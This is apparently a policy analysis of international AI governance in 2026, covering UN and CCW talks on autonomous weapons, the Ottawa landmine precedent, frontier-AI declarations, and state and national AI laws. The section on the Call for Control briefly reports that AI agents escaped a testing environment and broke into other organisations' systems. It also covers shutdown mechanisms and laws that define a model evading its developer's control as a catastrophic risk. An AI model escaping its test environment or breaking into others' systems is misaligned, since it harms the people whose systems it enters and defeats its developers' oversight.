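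A government can vote for the October resolution without wanting a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against. At least 33 governments must therefore have voted for the resolution without being on the coalition's list of treaty supporters.

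### Whether the declarations changed any votes

The voting record can't show whether the Belén or Port of Spain declarations changed how governments voted, because both came before the first resolution, so there is no earlier vote to compare. The Freetown Communiqué came between the 2023 and 2024 votes. Two West African governments, Mali and Niger, voted against the 2023 resolution in the First Committee but did not vote against the 2024 one. However, both had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, so the communiqué is an unlikely cause.

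Earlier working papers from the Geneva talks suggest that the declarations mostly recorded existing positions. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama and Peru signed a joint paper that the United Nations (2022) circulated months before the Belén conference. Nigeria and Sierra Leone also signed it, almost two years before the Freetown conference. In 2023, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, nine Latin American governments and three others sponsored a complete draft treaty, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

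The positions predate the regional declarations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that includes nearly all of Africa and the Caribbean, asked for a binding instrument in 2018. By 2020, about thirty countries had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and roughly half of them were Latin American.

The Caribbean is the most likely exception, since the declaration there may have turned passive supporters into active ones. No CARICOM member was among those thirty countries, and endorsing a common position of the Non-Aligned Movement takes little effort. After the Port of Spain conference, Trinidad and Tobago and Antigua and Barbuda sponsored the 2024 resolution, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the catalogue entry for the draft.

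All three host countries sponsored the 2024 resolution, and Costa Rica and Sierra Leone were again among the first sponsors of the following year's draft, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The conferences may have helped by giving small foreign ministries an agreed position and a reason to keep working on it. Brazil relied on the same kind of coordination when it appealed for binding rules on behalf of 47 states in September 2026, as did Algeria when it appealed on behalf of the African countries.

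The regions that issued declarations do not dominate the list of active supporters, which suggests that declarations were not the main way of recruiting governments. In November 2025 the United Nations (2025) circulated a joint paper on the Geneva talks on behalf of 44 governments. Twenty were European, although Europe's governments had issued no communiqué like Belén's, and twelve were Latin American. Nigeria and Sierra Leone were the only ECOWAS members, and both had been active before Freetown. No CARICOM members were among the 44, but few of them belong to the convention under which the talks take place.

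The most important change of vote, by the United States, went against the treaty. The country voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, then against those of 2025 and 2026, after a change of president. India moved the other way, voting against the resolution in 2023 but not opposing the one in 2026. Neither country belongs to a region that issued a declaration.

### The consensus rule in Geneva

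The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols set limits on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly asked for a sixth protocol.

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The General Assembly also adopted the driftnet resolutions without a vote, but a majority there could have called one, so Japan could not have blocked them alone.

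The parties to the CCW have not restricted another type of weapon since the mid-1990s, though they agreed a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, therefore slightly overstates the case when it claims that the consensus rule has kept the CCW from adopting any new weapons law for 30 years.

Even modest texts on autonomous weapons have failed. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that before the 2021 review conference, India and Cuba in particular objected to most of a draft by the group of government experts that conducts the talks, and the group's Belgian chair could issue it only as his personal summary. Cuba had called for a ban for years, so states that object to a text do not always oppose a treaty.

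The experts later had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). They could agree on what rules might contain without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered their August 2026 draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations (ICRC). In early September, the group adopted a set of elements by consensus after the United States and Russia had weakened the text.

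In their October 2023 *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked governments to open negotiations on a binding treaty and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". Some later news reports instead describe 2026 as the date for starting negotiations. In March 2026 the chair of the expert talks said governments would realistically miss the target, ThePrint reported. In August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, saying the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

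### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November 2026. Governments had three main proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin in 2027. They named no weapons to prohibit and proposed to build on the elements agreed in September (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed to draft non-binding guidelines.

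| Mandate | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding instrument |
| Adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument whose legal force is undecided |

On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the conference. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The EU attends as an observer, and Russia wanted to stop it from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference. The dispute forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and much of the work moved to talks closed to campaigners and observers. The parties never carried out their planned review of how well governments were applying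 the existing protocols.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, gave the most detailed account of the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes that a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".

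The treaty's supporters then gave way step by step. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. They next accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would become a protocol, but later dropped that presumption. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still provided for governments to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

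Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Diplomats quoted in the Guardian's account, which Antena 3 relayed, accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Some governments also argued that the existing laws of war, which already apply to autonomous weapons, were enough.

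Reports disagree about France and Germany. Antena 3 lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a binding law, while IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, puts them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one. The second account fits better with the joint paper of November 2025, which both governments supported. China's position is less clear. It abstained in the October vote, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position she considers calculated ambiguity.

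### What the two-year mandate is worth

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". She conceded that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", as Anews reported. The Red Cross committee said the conference had missed an opportunity, and urged governments to act on the call by 163 states for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

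Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, since the experts now have to produce an instrument and not only its possible elements. The timetable is also three years shorter than the United States had proposed. But the parties will need consensus on the text, and again on whether to make it a binding protocol. Russia or the United States can therefore spend two years weakening the text and still refuse to make it binding, so the Red Cross committee's more sceptical reading seems more accurate. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

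### The landmine route

Governments have negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW before. In May 1996 its parties agreed to tighten the limits on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated.

The organisers of the Ottawa process avoided the consensus rule in two ways. To take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, a government had to have endorsed the Brussels Declaration, a non-binding statement in favour of a total ban that 97 governments had signed that June. This kept governments that opposed a ban from shaping the text. The negotiating rules also allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States refused to sign the treaty after failing to get an exception for the Korean peninsula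 and more time to comply. That December, 122 governments signed it with no regional exceptions, and it entered into force in March 1999.

The treaty achieved a lot without the largest military powers. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, the legal trade has almost disappeared, and the number of people known to be killed or injured each year fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Some countries that had not joined also changed their behaviour. In 2014 the United States promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea.

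But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty. A later American president dropped the 2014 promise and his successor restored it, but in late 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine despite the promise. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then concluded that they could no longer do without mines, and all five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty had lasted a quarter of a century without Russia, but these countries stayed in it only while they did not expect to fight Russia.

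Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the Ottawa process, as other governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could also use the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) had recommended as one place to show support for negotiations. The Assembly can start treaty talks or adopt a treaty by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus, and days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. A third option is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which obliges the UN to call a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties ask for one. A single country could not then block the start of negotiations, though the conference might still need consensus to finish them.

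A treaty made in any of these ways could bind some countries with large arms industries, such as France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all supported the joint paper of 2025. The treaty would probably leave out the United States, Russia and Israel, and their absence would matter more than it did for landmines. Clearing minefields makes a country's own people safer whether or not Russia does the same, but giving up autonomous weapons does not protect a country from those of others. A country with a hostile neighbour may decide that it needs them for defence.

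## Declarations on frontier AI from 2023 to 2026

The Geneva talks concern a single use of AI. Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments and international summits also issued eight non-binding declarations on frontier models or on AI in general.

A declaration is more useful to later negotiators if its signatories name an activity, ask for something specific, set a date and choose a forum for the next step. Pacific leaders did most of this in the Tarawa Declaration. It also matters whether the critical states sign. Britain, France and Canada have AI developers of some importance, but the table below covers only the United States and China.

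| Declaration | Activity named | Main request | Date set | Next forum | US signed | China signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Developing and using frontier AI | Joint research on risks | None | Further summits | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Developing and using frontier AI | Shared thresholds for severe risk | Before the next summit | Paris summit | Yes | No |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | AI in general | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | None | UN and further summits | No | Yes |
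| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI in general | Wider access to AI | None | Voluntary projects | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Developing and releasing frontier models | Testing before release; exploring a new institution | None | UN | No | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Developing, using and releasing frontier models | Common evaluations, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | None | Existing network of AI institutes | No | No |
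| San Francisco, 15 November 2026 | Acquiring AI technology | Protection of supply chains | None | Working groups | Yes | No |
| Bridgetown, 23 November 2026 | Building AI capacity in the Global South | More investment | None reported | None reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Four summits

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They planned to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign.

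That summit took place in Paris nine months later, and the governments there agreed on no thresholds. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. In New Delhi a year later, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with voluntary commitments on spreading the benefits of AI.

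The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, while what signatories were asked to do had less to do with the risks of frontier models. The UN driftnet resolutions, by contrast, had become stricter. Vaguer wording did not always persuade the governments of countries where frontier developers are based, and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration.

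### The Call for Control

In July 2026 OpenAI said its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded by launching the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters.

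The official text, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
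- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but only governments can force an unwilling company to test its models, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They also named no thresholds and created no agency, as the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out. They did not ask for a slowdown either, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for one that same month.

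Making the requested pre-release testing mandatory would also not have prevented the summer's incidents, because the models did their damage while companies were testing them. A rule to prevent such accidents would have to cover what developers do with a model inside the company.

The launch list has 22 names. They are leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, including two from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. Either another government had joined overnight or that count included Finland twice. The launch list covers every inhabited continent except South America, and includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

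The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the call. Although Britain was absent, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI while his country chairs the G20 in 2027. Guterres welcomed the call, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that he also welcomed a new brief on the loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel on AI.

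### Who signed in Paris

Seven weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and company heads signed.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to promptly share information about serious incidents. Governments said they would give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use", the stage at which the summer's break-ins happened. The September request for testing had not covered that stage.

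It is unclear which governments signed the Paris declaration, because two government publications list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

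The Canadian list is probably right for the day of signing. The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the list may have been copied from a list of participants. El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his government had decided not to sign because it was too early to favour a particular approach. The declaration remained open, so more governments could still sign.

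The official wordings of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ. In the Élysée and Dutch texts, the participants want immediate results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian text leaves "verification" out of that sentence. The omission would matter to a treaty negotiator because verification, which means checking whether others keep their promises, is often the hardest part of arms control to agree on.

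US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the Paris Call has the consent of some of the companies it is meant to restrain, which the September text lacked.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Developers did promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but that promise means little in countries whose authorities have no such standards.

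The EU also had no official representative there, even though von der Leyen had signed the September call. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati report, contrasted this absence with the EU's role in writing common rules for its members.

### San Francisco and Bridgetown

Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They belong to Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department founded in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

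The San Francisco signatories want to restrict who obtains AI technology. They promised to jointly combat its theft and smuggling, and to protect the ports, power systems and computer networks that AI supply chains rely on, according to the US broadcaster VOA. The declaration defines sensitive technologies as those that would give "hostile actors" who acquired them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, a report for the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. The declaration does not name China. One of its five proposed working groups will deal with AI security, but another will promote "pro-innovation policy". The supply-chain promises do not limit what a signatory's own developers may train.

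Japan and Britain took part in the Paris meeting. Japan declined to sign there, and Britain probably declined too. Both signed in San Francisco within a week. Governments close to Washington may find it easier to join the United States in keeping AI technology from rivals than to join a safety text that the United States has not signed. But Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration, so a government can support both aims.

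A summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, ended on 23 November with a call for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that regions share pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres, who attended, asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

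Bridgetown's emphasis on access has a long history. Regional bodies had been asking for much the same since 2023.

| Region | Text | What governments agreed on | Date set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago Declaration, October 2023 | Work towards a regional council on AI ethics and policy | None |
| Southeast Asia | ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, February 2024 | Voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI | None |
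| Africa | African Union Continental AI Strategy, July 2024 | Investment in skills, data and computing, with national strategies and laws | 2025–2030 |
| Africa | Africa Declaration on AI, April 2025 | A planned fund of $60 billion for AI in Africa | None |

None of these texts calls for stopping or limiting the training of frontier models. Yet many of the same Latin American, Caribbean and African governments have demanded a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They expect to suffer from such weapons but hope to use frontier models. A proposal to restrict frontier models will therefore probably need to offer these governments access to the technology to win their support. The Call for Control seems to reflect this need, since it says that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

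### Shanghai and Pax Silica

At China's initiative, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in the city. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No country had publicly committed to joining before that week. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported that Guterres attended the ceremony.

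The Shanghai group has a treaty and an official seat, while Pax Silica is based on unenforceable declarations. But Pax Silica's members supply many of the goods that frontier developers need, so they can act together without a treaty by deciding whom to sell to.

Each group could spread rules among its members and to countries that want to join. A government that hopes to buy advanced American chips has a reason to adopt the security rules that Washington prefers. In diffusion research, a threat by Washington to withhold the chips would count as coercion, while a government tightening its rules early to attract data centres before its neighbours do would count as competition. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week after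 the first ten signatories (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

The Shanghai organisation would more plausibly work through learning and emulation, by training officials and circulating model standards. This is partly guesswork, because China has so far described the organisation's purpose only in general terms, as promoting cooperation and global governance.

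Countries that work with both the United States and China could face conflicting demands. On the day of the San Francisco signing, Tseng reported, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies based in China from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. A government that hosts such a data centre might have to keep Chinese customers out of it while participating alongside China in Shanghai.

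Rivalry can also discredit a rule that would otherwise be acceptable. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" and called AI a shared asset of humanity. China would probably raise the same objection to a safety standard from Pax Silica, whatever the standard's merits. The groups might still converge on technical matters, such as how to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, because a model that escaped control would harm both sides.

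### What Washington and Beijing agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. None of the larger declarations has placed specific duties on most of these developers. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September 2026 and promised more talks on AI safety. President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met later that week. The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, as Axios reported in September.

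The channel is supposed to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, for example, a quick warning might persuade the victim that nobody had ordered an attack. According to a Reuters report carried by VOA, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed the channel in September, but it was not yet working by mid-November and officials still relied mostly on contacting each other directly.

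Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. These plans are more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, which both governments had signed. They would not oblige either government to restrict its developers, although shared tests could later help the two sides define a limit and check each other's compliance.

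### What governments without frontier developers control

The Pacific states that opposed driftnets had leverage because foreign fleets wanted to use their fishing grounds and ports. Most signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier AI developer, and in 2026 they wanted something from the country that has one.

In June, Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to such models, according to News Times (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own models after American officials assessed its capabilities. The US government restricted frontier models within weeks and without a treaty. No other signatory of these declarations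 has comparable power over American developers, and governments that hope to become trusted partners may hesitate to confront the US.

The EU has some leverage over frontier developers because it is a large market and already has a law that binds them. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argued that the EU and the United States could hold developers to account now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He said a global agreement would take years, while fines in the billions or prison sentences for executives would quickly end irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

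Enforcing a law is faster than negotiating a treaty, as Spielkamp rightly says, but shutting a company out of a market works best against products it wants to sell there. A developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without offering it to European customers. Laws against hacking apply without a sale, but only after a model has broken into something.

Data-centre sites give some governments a second kind of influence. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call for Control, is building a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi with partners including OpenAI. The country could make safety testing a condition of using the site. But the campus depends on American chips, which Washington could withhold in response, and a developer that disliked the terms could train its models in the United States. Fishing crews could not relocate in this way, because they had to go where the albacore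 were.

Governments that do not host frontier AI companies also have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 they used those votes to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI, by 117 to 2, over American objections. They could create a larger institution the same way, and it could study models, publish standards and give governments a place to meet, but it could not inspect an American laboratory without American consent. The Assembly's driftnet resolutions were also non-binding, but they were backed by American pressure, and the United States now hosts most of the companies that a rule on frontier AI would restrict.

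Components are probably the strongest leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes their optics. The Dutch and German governments both signed the Call for Control, and the Dutch also signed the Paris Call. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips themselves. Of the autumn declarations whose signatories are known, South Korea signed only the San Francisco text, and Taiwan signed none.

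Withholding chipmaking machines would be a slow and blunt way to restrain AI developers. Factories would keep making chips with the equipment they already have, and a shortage would eventually hurt phone makers and hospitals along with AI companies. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the United States a way to retaliate. So far the Dutch government has mostly used its control over ASML in line with American policy. Since 2019, it has refused to let the company ship its most advanced machines to China.

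The driftnet protocols made a ban a condition of joining the planned albacore scheme. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call contains such a condition. Their signatories have neither offered frontier developers access to markets, sites or components in return for accepting a limit nor threatened to withhold it.

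## How national and state AI laws copy one another

California is home to several frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, unlike most signatories of the Call for Control. In September 2025 its governor signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and by July 2026 New York and Illinois had adopted much of its text. Lawmakers have copied the EU's AI Act, their other main source, less closely. South Korea's law, for example, has a similar outline but far smaller fines.

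### From the EU to South Korea

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan is legal but "high-risk", so its makers have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or later.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers wrote most of the Act's rules for these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train.

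South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | A short list, including social scoring | None |
| Sensitive uses | "High-risk": hiring, credit, medical devices, policing and others | "High-impact": hiring, loans, medical devices, energy, drinking water and others |
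| Threshold for the most powerful models | 10²⁵ calculations in training | 10²⁶ calculations in training, with further conditions |
| Duties above the threshold | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Identify and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents, report the results to the science ministry |
| Foreign companies | Must appoint a representative in the EU | Must appoint a representative in South Korea if they are large enough |
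| Highest fine | 7% of worldwide sales or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for duties on general-purpose models | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU and South Korean laws both put special duties on sensitive uses and on the most powerful models, and both require foreign companies to have a local contact for officials. South Korea left out the EU's bans and set far smaller fines. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

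South Korea's fines are also harder to incur. The science ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users that they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, for failing to appoint a representative, or for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties is therefore fined only if it also ignores such an order.

Korean legislators probably took ideas for their AI law from several countries, not just the EU. A Korean parliamentary subcommittee had approved an earlier AI bill in February 2023, before the EU finished its own law. The Korean threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training compute is ten times the EU's and matches the one in President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order. The term "high-impact" had appeared in a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

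Other Asian governments had the same European text to study but wrote different laws. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits some uses. Japan's law of May 2025 has no fines and relies on companies to cooperate.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA, a database of AI laws, contains the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

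The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
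- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing such risks. It must also publish its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send California a summary of risks from models the developer uses internally. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them. California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, but the law requires it to stop training or hold back a model only if it has promised to.

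California took the law's central idea from the major AI developers. The law's opening findings note that these companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill, and several business groups opposed it or asked for changes, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The original covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had used the same two thresholds. The original RAISE Act would also have banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,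 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one that largely follows California's SB 53, and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

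Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table below draws mainly on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
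| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
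| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Law firms disagree about New York's penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, with no higher figure for repeat offenders. Latham & Watkins give a maximum of $3 million for later violations, which is probably right, since Hochul's office announced the same figure.

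Illinois combined provisions from the earlier California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an official text from before the signing, defines a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. Its 72-hour deadline, registration requirement and higher penalty for repeat violations match New York's.

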